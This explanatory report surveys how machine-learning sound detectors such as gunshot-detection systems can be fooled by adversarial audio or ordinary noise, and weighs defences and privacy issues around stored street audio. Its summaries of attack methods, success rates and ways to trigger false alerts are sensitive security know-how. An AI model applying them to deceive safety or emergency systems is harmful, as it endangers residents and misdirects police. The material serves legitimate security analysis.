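How a network prepares its audio evidently mattered more than its internal design. The changes also had roughly a hundred times as much power relative to the sound as those in the first study, which probably explains part of the increase. Success varied by class, and 88% of the altered firework clips transferred to the recurrent network. The attacker had the same training recordings as the targets, which an outsider attacking a commercial system would not have.

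Later work reduced the protection a classifier gets from preparing audio differently from the network an attack was built on. *Enhancing Transferability of Audio Adversarial Example for Both Frequency- and Time-domain* (Tian, Long and colleagues, 2025) used one-second clips of city sounds. An attack built on a network that takes raw samples fooled that network 96% of the time, but fooled a spectrogram network of similar design only 19% of the time. The team then attacked one network of each kind together, continually adjusting the balance so that neither dominated the search. The resulting sounds fooled ordinary networks that weren't used to build them 29 to 70% of the time. Keeping a classifier's parameters secret therefore makes an attack less reliable, but doesn't rule it out.

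Another black-box approach needs no substitute model, because the attacker tries many changes on the target itself and keeps those that lower the score of the correct label. In *Adversarial attacks and robustness in deep neural networks for sound event detection*, Alexandropoulos (2025) reached a success rate of 76% this way on the most vulnerable network, but the added sound had about a third of the original's power and would have been easy to hear. With fainter changes, success fell to 40 to 50% on vulnerable networks and below 20% on more robust ones. The search also requires seeing the score after every attempt, which a researcher can do but somebody in the street trying to deceive a gunshot detection system cannot.

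### Inserting and erasing events

The danger for an alarm is that an attacker could make the classifier report a particular event that didn't happen or miss one that did. *Adversarial Attacks Against Audio Surveillance Systems* (Ntalampiras, 2022) tests both on a classifier that sorted sounds into gunshots, car crashes and ordinary city background. Before any attack, its accuracy was 99.1% on recordings from professional sound-effects collections.

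The most effective of four attack methods made the classifier mistake background sounds for gunshots or crashes almost every time, but none hid more than about 15% of the real gunshots and crashes. The attacks tended to add energy to a spectrogram rather than remove it, and Ntalampiras suspects that a sharp bang is hard to smooth away. The paper presents the attacker as knowing nothing about the classifier, but the methods, as described, use the classifier's loss to choose the changes, so the results are best read as white-box results. The methods also altered the spectrogram directly, so an attacker would still have to produce a real sound with that spectrogram.

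The attack called Mirage and Mute, which Su and colleagues published in October 2025, is better at removing events and works on the audio itself. It targets sound event detectors. Earlier attacks often changed the wrong cells in a detector's grid of classes and moments as well. Inserting an alarm might erase the speech before it, for instance, and an operator could notice that something was wrong. Su and colleagues added a second term to the loss:

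$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{rest}}$$

The first term is small when the chosen cells match the attacker's target, and the second when all other cells stay unchanged. α sets the weight of the second term. The attack also alters only the part of the recording where the chosen event is to appear or disappear.

The team edited three-second stretches in 1,000 recordings and compared the results with those of earlier attacks. "Intended" is the share of the chosen moments that changed as the attacker wanted, and "unintended" is the share of the rest of the grid that also changed.

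| Attack | Older detector: intended | Older detector: unintended | Newer detector: intended | Newer detector: unintended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack on the whole clip | 91.3% | 12.2% | 99.1% | 3.6% |
| Earlier attack on part of the clip | 76.7% | 2.1% | 50.9% | 0.5% |
| Mirage and Mute | 81.8% | 5.2% | 91.8% | 0.7% |

The newer detector was easier to manipulate, even though it is better at recognising sounds. Su and colleagues suggest that it separates events more cleanly, so an attacker can change one without disturbing the others. The attack also worked with several edits at once. With three two-second edits per recording, it changed the newer detector's output at 96.6% of the chosen moments and 1.1% of the rest.

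These percentages are calculated over moments rather than whole attacks. If an attacker erases 92% of a three-second event, about a quarter of a second remains in the grid, which might still set off an alarm unless the software deletes it as too short to be real.

The attack was white-box, and Su and colleagues tested it only on files, with no loudspeaker or microphone. The changes were also much stronger than in the early experiments. On the newer detector, they had about 4% of the sound's power, all within the edited stretch, so a listener might well hear them. Their strength probably made them harder to disrupt. Adding noise reduced the success rate on the newer detector only from 92% to 81%, and removing high frequencies reduced it to 51%.

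Speed used to be another limit. One of the strongest older methods needs about six seconds of computing for each clip of city sound, so it cannot keep up with live audio. Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, trained a second network in advance to produce the changes in a single pass, which took about four milliseconds. A classifier of city sounds gave 97.2% of the altered clips the label the attacker had chosen, and it mislabeled 99.1% when the attacker would accept any wrong label.

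Training that second network required full access to the target, and Bhattacharya and colleagues left black-box attacks for future work. They did not measure how audible the changes were. Even if the changes could be calculated instantly, an attacker would first have to record the sound, and by then the original sound of a breaking window would already have reached the alarm's microphone.

### From a file to a street

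In a file, the classifier receives exactly the sum of the original sound *s* and the change *d*. On a street, the two usually come from different places. A microphone then records

$$r(t) = (h_1 * s)(t) + (h_2 * d)(t-\tau) + n(t)$$

where the asterisk is shorthand for the echo formula given earlier. The first path, *h*₁, runs from the real event to the microphone. The second, *h*₂, runs from the attacker's loudspeaker and includes the distortion that the loudspeaker adds. The attacker's timing is off by τ, and *n* is all the other noise. A change that works in a file can fail because of any of these terms.

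Timing is probably the hardest part to get right. A 4,000-hertz wave reverses every 4.3 centimetres, so if the path to the microphone is that much longer than the attacker assumed, the 4,000-hertz part of the change arrives inverted. In the toy example, inverting the change would raise the score from 0.20 to 0.44, making the gunshot easier to detect. A spectrogram discards some of this timing, but its brightness still depends on whether the original sound and the change reinforce or cancel each other.

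An attacker faces a further difficulty with a network of sensors, because no single timing of the added sound is right for all of them. If a loudspeaker 10 metres from a gun plays at the moment of the shot, its sound reaches some sensors up to 29 milliseconds before the muzzle blast and others up to 29 milliseconds after it, while the blast lasts only about 2 milliseconds. ShotSpotter's 2021 classifier used audio from two sensors, so the attacker would have to deceive it with two versions of the same added sound, each misaligned with the blast by a different amount.

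Nearly all the evidence on over-the-air attacks, in which the altered sound travels through the air to the microphone, comes from speech. In those attacks, one loudspeaker typically plays the original words and the change together, already aligned, which helps the attacker. An attacker could do the same with an altered recording meant to cause a false alarm, though playing an ordinary recording of a gunshot might be simpler. To hide a real gunshot or breaking window, the attacker has to play the change separately and make it overlap with the real sound at the microphone.

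Even with that advantage, results have varied widely. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) describes a program that prepares for echo by searching for a change that works on average across echoes recorded in many places, rather than on one clean recording. *Imperio* (2019) reports that sounds designed for varied rooms remained effective in a lecture room, a meeting room and an office, even though the method used no measurements of those rooms. But *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), which also simulated echo, reports "only minimal success" in a real room. Its simulation may have left out the distortion of the loudspeaker and microphone.

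A more recent attack did survive playback. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), a speech recogniser got 7% of words wrong when researchers played normal recordings to a phone, and 78% wrong when they played altered ones. The phone faced the loudspeaker indoors, at a fixed volume, and the researchers left other rooms, distances and noise levels for future work. Other tests have been even less like street conditions. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) used attacks recorded in a soundproof studio with the microphone 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker. In open air, the same loudspeaker would be about 40 decibels quieter at a microphone 30 metres away.

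An attacker can turn up the volume to compensate, but then people notice. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) reports that listeners can typically hear attacks that work through the air. The sound may be conspicuous near the loudspeaker even if it is faint at the microphone. *Room for Error* (Cullen, Marchant and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the sound separately at each location, and criticises earlier research for ignoring both room acoustics and the risk of detection. This criticism also implies that some tests have underestimated attackers. In more than 8 million simulated trials, attacks that took acoustics into account raised the word error rate by up to 94.5% relative to attacks that did not.

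Some kinds of background noise stop most attacks, while others barely affect them. *AS2T* (2022) simulated attacks on a speaker-recognition program. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time with real room echo. White noise with a tenth of the signal's power cut that to 7.5%, but with the babble of other voices at the same level, the attacks succeeded 91% of the time. Traffic and voices concentrate their energy in some frequency bands and leave others fairly clear, so a noisy street may protect a classifier less than experiments with white noise suggest.

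A carefully designed change might still deceive a street sensor. Subramanian, Ntalampiras, Tian, Su, Bhattacharya and their colleagues all tested sound event systems on digital audio, so the success rate through a loudspeaker is unknown.

### Ordinary noise as an attack

Noise that isn't tailored to the classifier avoids most of these obstacles because it doesn't require precise timing or knowledge of the network. In 2021, dos Santos and Nilizadeh tested white noise and everyday background noise against classifiers for security-related sounds and against a commercial home device. The classifiers and the device became much less accurate. A low level of white noise made a classifier mislabel nearly every gunshot.

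This fits the earlier finding by Subramanian and colleagues that adding noise to altered gunshots did not restore their label. An attack and poor recording conditions can also look the same. A generator beside a sensor could hide a gunshot whether someone put it there for that purpose or to power a food stall.

Dos Santos and Nilizadeh then tried two countermeasures. They retrained the classifiers on disturbed recordings with the correct labels, and they used software to remove noise before classification. Separately or together, these improved performance under attack by nearly 50%, which recovered only part of the loss.

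In experiments by Tian and colleagues, attacks generated with other neural networks fooled classifiers retrained on altered sounds less than 9% of the time, but those attacks weren't designed to defeat the retraining. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) also found that retraining made classifiers more resistant, although the strongest attacks still badly degraded all of them. Noise removal helped less in Alexandropoulos's thesis, lowering the success of black-box attacks by 5 to 10%. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested mathematical guarantees of resistance and found that the typical guarantee for environmental sounds covered only changes with less than a ten-millionth of the sound's power.

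## What attacks add to the risk and what defences achieve

Most people who want to mislead an alarm have an easier option than adversarial examples, which take expertise to make. There is also little evidence that adversarial examples work through a microphone on a street.

### Who would gain

| System | Who might want it to fail | Easiest method |
|---|---|---|
| Gunshot detection system | Someone who wants police at a certain address, or away from one | Set off firecrackers or a blank-firing pistol |
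| Noise camera | A driver avoiding a fine | Slow down near the camera or cover the number plate |
| Aggression detector in a school | A pupil who wants to disrupt a lesson | Scream |
| Glass-break detection at home | A burglar | Get in without breaking glass, or cut the power |
| Fall detector | Someone who robs or mistreats the resident | Unplug it |

None of these methods requires knowledge of the classifier. An adversarial example would not help the driver much, because a noise camera doesn't need a learned classifier to measure the sound level or find the source.

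A shooter has little reason to hide the sound of a gun, because an alert doesn't identify anyone and in New York the first officers arrived an average of about four and a half minutes after the sound. The attack would also have to work on several sensors at once, usually without the shooter knowing where they are. A burglar has more reason to hide the sound of a breaking window, but would have to play the altered sound at the moment the window breaks.

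People who review a classifier's output can change the result without altering the sound. In a 2016 New York case described in *shots in the dark*, software labelled a sound as a helicopter, and a ShotSpotter analyst changed the label to gunshots after police contacted the company. A judge later threw out the conviction of a man charged with shooting at police and called the evidence unreliable. The company replied that critics had confused its real-time alerts with the later analysis its staff do for investigations. The case shows that contact from police can be enough to change a label, though it doesn't show that anyone acted in bad faith.

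### False triggers and floods of alerts

Playing an ordinary recording of a gunshot avoids most of the difficulties of an adversarial example. The attacker does not need to match the timing of another sound, and a little echo may even make the recording more convincing, since real gunshots in a city echo too.

Human review is also a weaker safeguard against a recording of a gun than against subtly altered background noise. A reviewer would probably reject the altered noise, because it still sounds like background noise to a person, but a good recording may sound just like a gun. Reviewers also have little room to express doubt. According to Associated Press, New York police asked the company not to send them alerts labelled "probable gunfire". Experts said that such guidance, combined with the time pressure, could push reviewers towards calling a sound a gunshot.

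Playback attacks are harder outdoors. ShotSpotter's sensors discard quiet pulses, and at least three sensors must pick up a sound before the system can send an alert, so the sound has to carry a few hundred metres. A phone is unlikely to be loud enough for that, though a firecracker or a blank-firing pistol might be. In a school corridor or a living room, a phone could well be loud enough.

It is unclear whether anyone has deliberately triggered a working gunshot detection system in this way. Police records might not show it, because officers who found nothing would record the alert as unconfirmed, as they did with 82% of New York's alerts in June 2023. The company argued in its reply to the city's audit, quoted by ASIS International, that perpetrators don't stay at the scene, but someone who set off an alert with a firecracker could also leave before police arrived.

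For now, ordinary sounds look like a more serious threat to these classifiers than subtle attacks. Pupils playing guessing games accidentally set off an aggression detector every 13 seconds, and testers found the SECURES gunshot system useless to police around New Year's Eve, presumably because of fireworks. The evidence for subtle attacks, by contrast, comes from experiments on digital audio.

An attacker could also set off many false alerts at once. In Chicago, an alert kept at least three officers busy for about 20 minutes. Twenty false alerts within a few minutes could occupy 60 officers if dispatchers treated each one as a shooting. Dispatchers would probably notice the burst and hold some cars back, but they might then also delay the response to a real shooting. In a school or a home, an attacker might set off repeated false alarms to get people to switch the detector off.

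### Why average accuracy gives no assurance

Testers can measure ordinary errors in advance. If a glass-break detector catches 95% of 1,000 representative recordings, its true recall on such sounds is probably within about 1.4 percentage points of that figure. But this test doesn't measure how well the detector works against a burglar who has found a way to make it fail.

Suppose burglars break windows in 100 homes that have this detector, and one of them commits three of the break-ins using a method that defeats it 90% of the time.

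| | Ordinary burglars | Burglar with a method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the detector misses one break-in | 5% | 90% |
| Chance that it misses three in a row | 1 in 8,000 | 73% |

Recall over all 100 break-ins hardly changes, at about 92.5%, although three households have almost no protection. The first column assumes that errors are independent, which isn't always true. A detector next to a noisy refrigerator may miss every break-in, but the owner can discover that by testing it at home.

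The same problem affects false alarms. In the hypothetical city from earlier, the classifier mistakes 1% of other bangs for gunshots. That rate is an average over sounds such as fireworks and slammed doors, but an attacker would choose whatever sounds most like a gun. If a blank-firing pistol triggers the classifier 90% of the time, an attacker could use one to send armed police to a chosen address at a chosen time. One such shot a day would raise the measured false alarm rate only from 1.00% to 1.01%.

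### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers alter the training sounds to deceive the network, keep the correct labels, and train the network on the altered sounds. The network learns to withstand the worst change within a limit ε:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{|d_i|\le\epsilon}\ L\big(f_w(x+d),\,y\big)$$

The inner step searches for the most damaging change *d*, as an attacker would, and the outer step adjusts the network's weights *w* to reduce that damage. A thorough search for every clip would make training very slow, so developers often use a single-step attack.

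*Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers* (Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal, 2020) tested adversarial training on six networks, using two collections of everyday and city sounds. The training lowered accuracy on unaltered sounds by 7 to 29 percentage points. The most accurate network fell from 91% to 65% on a collection of ten types of city sound, including gunshots. After the training, attacks succeeded only about half the time when the researchers limited the size of the changes. Without that limit, attacks still fooled every network more than 90% of the time, though they needed changes 1.4 to 2.9 times as large as before the training. This would be a poor trade-off for a gunshot detector, because it would be less accurate every day, even when nobody was attacking it.

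More recent work suggests that the loss is avoidable. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* reports on two networks trained on clean recordings of single birds and tested on field recordings. With a newer form of adversarial training, their average precision on unaltered field recordings rose from 0.38 to 0.41 for one network and 0.42 for the other. On a set with heavy background noise and overlapping calls, it rose from 0.25 to 0.31 and 0.32.

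Resistance to attack improved much less. It was scored from 0, meaning the classifier stops working, to 1, meaning the attack does no damage. Under fairly weak attacks, adversarial training raised the two networks' scores from 0.02 and 0.03 to 0.10 and 0.15. When the attacker could make changes five times as large, both scores fell below 0.01 with or without the training. For a city, adversarial training may therefore be more useful against domain shift than against attackers, although nobody knows whether the gains for birdsong carry over to gunshots.

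### A different spectrogram or network

Developers can also choose a type of spectrogram or network that is harder to fool. In *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2019) combined a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, with spectrograms made from wavelets, which are short wave shapes used in place of the Fourier transform's steady waves. They proposed this as a compromise between accuracy and resistance to attack.

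*From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2022) compared types of spectrogram as inputs to a neural network. On city sounds, wavelet spectrograms gave the highest accuracy, at 92 to 95%. One of the strongest attacks needed about 4,700 to 4,900 rounds of calculation against them, compared with 2,600 to 3,300 against an ordinary spectrogram. The extra rounds would do little to deter an attacker who can run a computer overnight, and the attack's success score was still at least 0.93 out of 1, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for the ordinary spectrogram.

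Within each type of spectrogram, the settings that gave the best accuracy also tended to make the network easier to fool. A buyer who picks the classifier with the best test score might therefore get one of the more vulnerable ones.

Resistance to random noise doesn't guarantee resistance to attack either. *Robustness of Neural Architectures for Audio Event Detection* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested four networks on about 20,000 video soundtracks with 527 kinds of sound, adding both the noise and the attack directly to the spectrogram. The table gives the mean average precision, where 1 is perfect.

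| Type of network | Unaltered | Random noise | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, which compares all parts of the spectrogram | 0.411 | 0.248 | 0.260 |
| Convolutional, which looks for local patterns | 0.382 | 0.165 | 0.011 |
| Convolutional with a transformer | 0.411 | 0.056 | 0.164 |
| Convolutional with a memory for earlier sounds | 0.406 | 0.049 | 0.082 |

The purely convolutional network was second best under noise but by far the worst under attack. The noise and the attack were not equally strong, so the results don't show which is more harmful in general. The transformer did best in both tests, but Li and colleagues mention that it looked much weaker on other measures, which casts some doubt on its robustness.

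They also replaced half of each ten-second clip with silence. A single five-second gap reduced scores by about a fifth. Spreading the same amount of silence over the clip in quarter-second gaps cut scores to between 0.02 and 0.07. An attacker can't silence real-world sound in this pattern, but a faulty connection might drop audio in a similar way.

### Filters and attack detectors

A filter is meant to remove the attacker's change before classification. Su and colleagues tested several against their own attack, Mirage and Mute. On the newer of their two detectors, removing high frequencies worked best and nearly halved the attack's success rate. On the older one, the best filter smoothed the waveform but cut the success rate only from 82% to 71%.

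These figures are probably optimistic, because Su and colleagues designed the attack without accounting for the filters. An attacker who knew that a system removes high frequencies could put the whole change into lower ones. Sallo and colleagues describe a similar weakness in many published defences, which hide from the attacker how changes to the sound affect the loss. Stronger attacks approximate this relationship and succeed anyway. A test of a defence therefore has to include attackers who know how it works and have time to adapt.

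An attack detector instead looks for signs that someone has altered the sound. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* does this for systems that recognise a speaker's voice, using 800 hours of altered speech, most of it played through loudspeakers and recorded on phones. At least a third of the attacks still worked after playback. The paper's detector learns only from genuine recordings and flags anything too different from them, so it doesn't need examples of every attack. Its equal error rate was 11.2%, meaning that at one threshold it missed 11.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged the same share of genuine recordings.

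In the hypothetical city with 10,000 bangs a day, such a detector would flag about 1,120 genuine sounds daily, which is far too many, even if nobody attacked the system. If the system ignored flagged sounds, it would miss about one real gunshot in nine. Sending them to reviewers would add far more work than the 110 clips a day they already check. The error rate could also be higher than with speech, because a street produces many genuine sounds that are unlike anything in the training data. The detector may also fail to catch someone firing a blank, because there may be no altered sound to detect.

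### Guarantees with a narrow range

Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a test against known attacks. The system makes many copies of a sound, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least *p*, above one half, under noise of strength σ, then no change smaller than *R* can alter the result:

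$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance on the bell curve, and *R* limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved that this is the best possible guarantee of its kind. Its photograph classifier gave a correct and guaranteed label for 49% of images when *R* was 0.5, equivalent to changing one colour value in one pixel by half its range.

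For everyday sounds, Park and colleagues obtained a correct label with some guarantee for 66 to 69% of clips. They used 10,000 noisy copies per clip, which would be a lot of computation for a small street sensor. Even when all 10,000 copies agree, the formula gives an *R* of only about 3.2 times σ. To cover changes as strong as those in Mirage and Mute, the noise would need more than 300 times the power of the sound, and no classifier could recognise anything through it. The noise has to be strong in all 80,000 samples of the clip, while an attacker can choose small changes that all push the classifier's output in the same direction.

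A buyer should also ask what a certificate covers. Adding noise to the spectrogram instead of the waveform raised the guaranteed share from 65.5 to 68.4% at the highest noise level, but the guarantee then applied to changes in the spectrogram, not in the sound. Clipping the loudest samples after adding noise, a routine step in audio software, lowered the share from 68.7 to 53.7% at the lowest noise level. No certificate of this kind covers a recorded gunshot or a firecracker, because either sound changes the input by far more than *R*.

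### Agreement between sensors and cameras

A system can also wait until two detectors agree. The table applies this to the hypothetical city, assuming that each detector has a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and that they miss gunshots independently.

| Rule | True alerts per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| Both must agree, no shared causes of false alarms | 9.0 | 1 | 90% |
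| Both must agree, half of the false alarms shared | 9.0 | 50 | 15% |

The large gain in the second row depends on the detectors making different mistakes. Two microphones with the same classifier often make the same mistakes, since a firework that sounds like a gunshot to a microphone on one roof will probably sound like one to a microphone on the next.

The rule also affects which attacks are easy. If both detectors must register a gunshot before an alert is sent, an attacker can hide one by deceiving only one detector. If either can send an alert, the attacker must deceive both to hide a shot but only one to cause a false alarm. A network of many sensors is harder to deceive. If six sensors pick up a shot and three are enough for an alert, the attacker has to defeat four to hide it. But a blank-firing pistol can still cause a false alarm, because it makes a real bang at a real location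 and all six sensors will detect it.

Video is a more independent check because a firecracker and a gun look different. SoundThinking says ShotSpotter alerts can automatically point and zoom cameras towards the location, but gives no figure for how many false alarms this catches. A camera that turns only after the alert may miss what made the sound.

Sound can interfere with cameras too. *Giving AI a Headache* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which ultrasound disrupted the motion sensors that stabilise a camera's image, blurring the picture so that software failed to recognise objects in nearly every attempt. Ultrasound fades quickly in air, so those attacks worked only at short range. The paper's own attack uses low-frequency sound, which carries further, to shake the camera's structure, and this can disturb even cameras without stabilisation. People nearby could easily notice a loud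 hum aimed at a camera, and darkness or a parked van makes a picture useless far more often. Even a clear picture can't rule out a gunshot outside the camera's view.

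## Recorded speech, stored audio and insecure devices

A gunshot sensor has to record continuously, because a shot is over before any software can recognise it. The sensor therefore also records nearby conversations. Even a perfectly accurate classifier would need this recording, so people's privacy depends on what happens to the sound afterwards.

### How speech gets into a gunshot clip

ShotSpotter's sensors have microphones similar to those in a phone, usually mounted 6 to 9 metres above the ground, according to the Policing Project's *Privacy Audit & Assessment of ShotSpotter, Inc.'s Gunshot Detection Technology*. At that height they pick up shouting much better than ordinary speech. By the distance rule given earlier for noise cameras, speech drops from about 60 decibels at one metre to about 41 at nine metres, while a shout drops from 90 to about 71. Traffic would drown out the speech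 by day, but perhaps not on a quiet street at night.

SoundThinking's system can upload speech even if voices never trigger its sensors. Once three sensors have detected a bang, the system uploads clips that run from one second before the gunfire to one second after it, including any words picked up in that time. SoundThinking's *Overview of Community Privacy Protections* (2026) plausibly claims that voices never trigger a sensor because they are not sharp enough or loud enough to reach three sensors.

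The company also says that a voice would have to be loud enough to be heard over the gunfire. This is true only of words spoken during a shot. In the second before the first shot, a voice only has to be audible over the street noise. An exchange of fire that lasts ten seconds would produce a clip of about twelve seconds, which could include whatever people shout between shots.

| Stage | Safeguard | Limit |
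|---|---|---|
| Capture | Only a sudden, loud sound triggers the system | The microphone records everything else too |
| Buffer | The sensor overwrites audio after 30 hours | More than a day of street sound is always in storage |
| Upload | Only short clips leave the sensor automatically | A clip can contain words and names |
| Retention | The sensor deletes the rest | The company keeps clips indefinitely |
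| Access | Nobody can listen live, and a log records each download from the buffer | The company's own supervisors check the log |

None of these safeguards removes speech. SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter Community Privacy Protections* (2023) says the company never modifies the audio. Removing speech would be difficult because a gunshot has energy at the same frequencies as a voice, so a filter that blocked voices would also damage the sound of the gunshot. A second classifier could find speech and silence it, but it would make mistakes, and a defence lawyer could object that the company had edited the evidence.

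### Voices as evidence

Prosecutors have used voices recorded by gunshot sensors in murder cases. According to Splinter's *Is NYC's new gunshot detection system recording private conversations?*, a ShotSpotter sensor in Oakland, California, recorded Tyrone Lyles asking "Ar, why you do me like that, dude?" as he lay dying on a street in 2007. The recording helped convict Arliton Johnson of first-degree murder.

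Gecas (2016), in *Gunfire Game Changer or Big Brother's Hidden Ears?*, describes a second case, from New Bedford, Massachusetts. At 12:30 a.m. on 2 December 2011, sensors there recorded gunfire and part of a street argument, including the words "No, Jason! No, Jason!" A stray bullet killed a 20-year-old man. Jason Denison, who had denied being involved, was one of two men charged with the murder. Defence lawyers compared the recording to a wiretap, for which police need a warrant. The prosecution answered that people who yell at each other in public cannot expect privacy.

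EFF reports that the California court admitted the voices as evidence and the Massachusetts court excluded them. In 2015, the Massachusetts court rejected the argument that the defendant had a constitutional expectation of privacy, but held that the recording broke the state's wiretap law. The use of recorded voices as evidence may therefore depend on which state the sensor is in.

Gecas considers the technology constitutional as long as it only detects gunfire, and proposes that courts draw a firm line between gunshots and all other sound. That line would be harder for judges to apply when somebody shouts a name between two shots than when the recording contains only gunfire, because the same few seconds of audio contain evidence of both the shooting and who may have been there.

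By 2016 the company had acknowledged three cases, out of about three million incidents, in which its sensors recorded people shouting at the scene of gunfire. These are probably cases that someone noticed, so they don't show how many clips contain speech. Researchers could estimate that number by listening to a random sample of clips.

### The NYU assessment

In February 2019, Toronto's police dropped plans to use ShotSpotter after residents raised privacy and other concerns. The company then approached the Policing Project, the New York University centre that later studied St. Louis County. The centre suggested a privacy assessment. The company paid for the centre's time and travel, on top of the funding mentioned earlier.

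The Policing Project insisted on full access to policies, procedures and staff, and on control of the text, which the company checked only for factual errors. Its reviewers read internal documents, interviewed staff and watched the review centre at work. They did not examine the system's accuracy, and they describe no test of how much speech a sensor picks up, which would have been the most direct way to measure the risk.

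They concluded that the risk of voice surveillance was "extremely low" in practice, mainly because the sensors soon delete nearly everything and the police never control the stored audio. Before 2012, police departments controlled the review and downloading of audio.

The centre made eleven recommendations, and the company adopted nearly all of them with at most slight changes:

| | Before the assessment | After it |
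|---|---|---|
| Audio stored on each sensor | 72 hours | 30 hours |
| Clip of a shot that the system had missed | Up to 2 seconds before and 4 after | 1 second before and after |
| Downloads longer than a minute | No such approval rule | A supervisor must approve |
| Staff access to sensor audio | Included some executives | Only staff who need it |

The buffer exists so that staff can look for missed gunshots. Police were requesting three or four such searches a day across all the company's customers, and had to supply evidence such as shell casings. Staff first look at pictures of the sound, then download only the part that resembles a shot. Most requests arrived within 30 hours, so shortening the buffer had little effect on the company. The Policing Project decided against recommending that the company eliminate the buffer, because nobody could then check for missed shots.

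Other changes depend on the company's resolve. It promised to refuse requests for longer recordings and to fight subpoenas, but a judge can still order it to hand over the recordings. It agreed only to make reasonable efforts to avoid sensitive places such as public housing, houses of worship and clinics, because a complete ban would leave gaps in coverage.

The company also agreed not to tell the police the sensors' exact locations, so that officers would not think of a particular sensor as a source of recordings. That protection weakened when someone leaked sensor locations to *Wired*. The leak was the first public disclosure of the locations, according to Gwidt of the American Civil Liberties Union in Wisconsin.

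The funding is a fair reason for caution. Farhang Heydari, the Policing Project's executive director, acknowledges in an ABA Journal article that certification can whitewash a technology, though he denies that the centre gave ShotSpotter a stamp of approval. The assessment still produced facts that outsiders lacked. When the ACLU had earlier asked ShotSpotter's chief executive how long sensors kept audio, he answered "hours or days not weeks", and the interviewer guessed 48 hours. The assessment showed that they kept it for 72 hours.

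### How long the audio lasts now

SoundThinking still gives 30 hours as the limit, but *ShotSpotter* (2026), the New York police department's policy on the system, says that sensors store 24 hours. New York may have its own setting, or one of the documents may be wrong. Even at 24 hours each, the city's more than 2,000 sensors hold about 48,000 hours of sound at any moment, or five and a half years.

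It is also unclear which clips the company keeps. The Policing Project says in one place that the company keeps audio only if the software or a reviewer detects a gunshot, but elsewhere that it keeps clips of any loud, sudden sound detected by at least three sensors, which would include fireworks. New York's policy says that only recordings of confirmed gunfire are kept beyond the 24 hours. Under the three-sensor description, the company would have kept a clip of each of the 648,332 sounds that reviewers rejected in Chicago in eleven months of 2021.

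Once a clip reaches the police, it falls under their rules rather than SoundThinking's deletion rule, which covers sound still on the sensor. In New York, officers may store the clip in a case file, and how long it stays there depends on how the case ends. The department limits access to officers who need the information for their duties, and its technology bureau can check who has searched for it.

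Deletion can also harm a defendant. Silvon Simmons, the defendant in the 2016 helicopter case described earlier, alleged in a civil suit that the company and the police in Rochester, New York, had "lost, deleted and/or destroyed" the stored audio of the shooting, according to Vice's *Police Are Telling ShotSpotter to Alter Evidence From Gunshot-Detecting AI*. Whether or not the allegation is true, a short buffer protects the privacy of everyone who walks past the sensor but gives an accused person only a day or so to request a recording that might help them. A rule to preserve the relevant minutes of audio as soon as police shoot or arrest somebody would avoid much of this conflict.

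### Microphones and cameras in Orléans

A microphone can detect sounds without keeping any audio. In October 2021, the French city of Orléans agreed to let the company Sensivic test detectors for "abnormal noises" such as gunshots, breaking glass and cries. Each detector split the sound into pieces about 10 milliseconds long and compared them with the sounds it was meant to find. If one matched, a nearby surveillance camera turned towards the source and an operator received an alert.

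France's data protection authority, CNIL (2023), found that the detectors neither recorded nor transmitted sound, and that no piece of data lasted longer than 64 milliseconds, which is shorter than most spoken syllables. This protects speech much better than a 30-hour buffer does, but nobody can listen to the sound later to check whether an alert was right.

The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net nevertheless complained to the authority and sued the city. The group's *Plainte concernant l'expérimentation à Orléans d'un dispositif de détection automatisée de sons* (2021) compares the project with one in Saint-Étienne that had drawn a warning from the authority in 2019. The city argued that its devices only detected vibrations and did not capture sound. But sound is vibration, and the detectors contained microphones that covered 50 to 16,000 hertz, a range easily wide enough for speech.

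On 12 July 2024, the Tribunal administratif d'Orléans (2024) annulled the contract. It found that the system as a whole processed personal data, because an operator who received an alert could use the camera to identify whoever was near the noise. French law allows such processing only on certain grounds, one of which is that it is necessary for a public task. The court held that the system, even if useful for the mayor's policing powers, was not necessary for them. It ordered the city to pay the association €1,500.

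The authority had already concluded in September 2023 that the linked system was unlawful, partly for a different reason. The law at the time let towns install surveillance cameras only if they did not capture sound. The authority formally reminded the city and the company of their legal obligations and told them that only a specific law could provide an adequate framework for such devices.

Orléans cut the link between the detectors and its cameras in October 2022, but Sensivic kept the detectors running to improve its product. CNIL held that the detectors alone, as configured when it inspected them, did not process personal data. La Quadrature du Net (2023) called this a clear error of law, arguing that the detectors still served a policing purpose and captured personal data before anonymising it.

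The court did not have to settle this point, because the contract provided for the link to cameras. La Quadrature du Net's *First victory in court against AI-powered audio surveillance* therefore overstates the ruling by presenting it as a declaration that such surveillance is illegal in general. Its claim that the ruling lets associations challenge such contracts is better supported. The court saw no need to order the city to stop using the detectors or to delete recordings, since the link was already gone and there were no recordings.

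A camera can guard against false alarms by providing an independent check on whether a bang was a gunshot, but in Orléans the camera turned a brief, anonymous sound into information about a person.

### From gunshots to human distress

Once a city has microphones on its streets, the supplier can give them a new task with a software update. Flock Safety marketed its Raven microphones for detecting gunshots, and in 2025 it moved towards detecting human distress as well.

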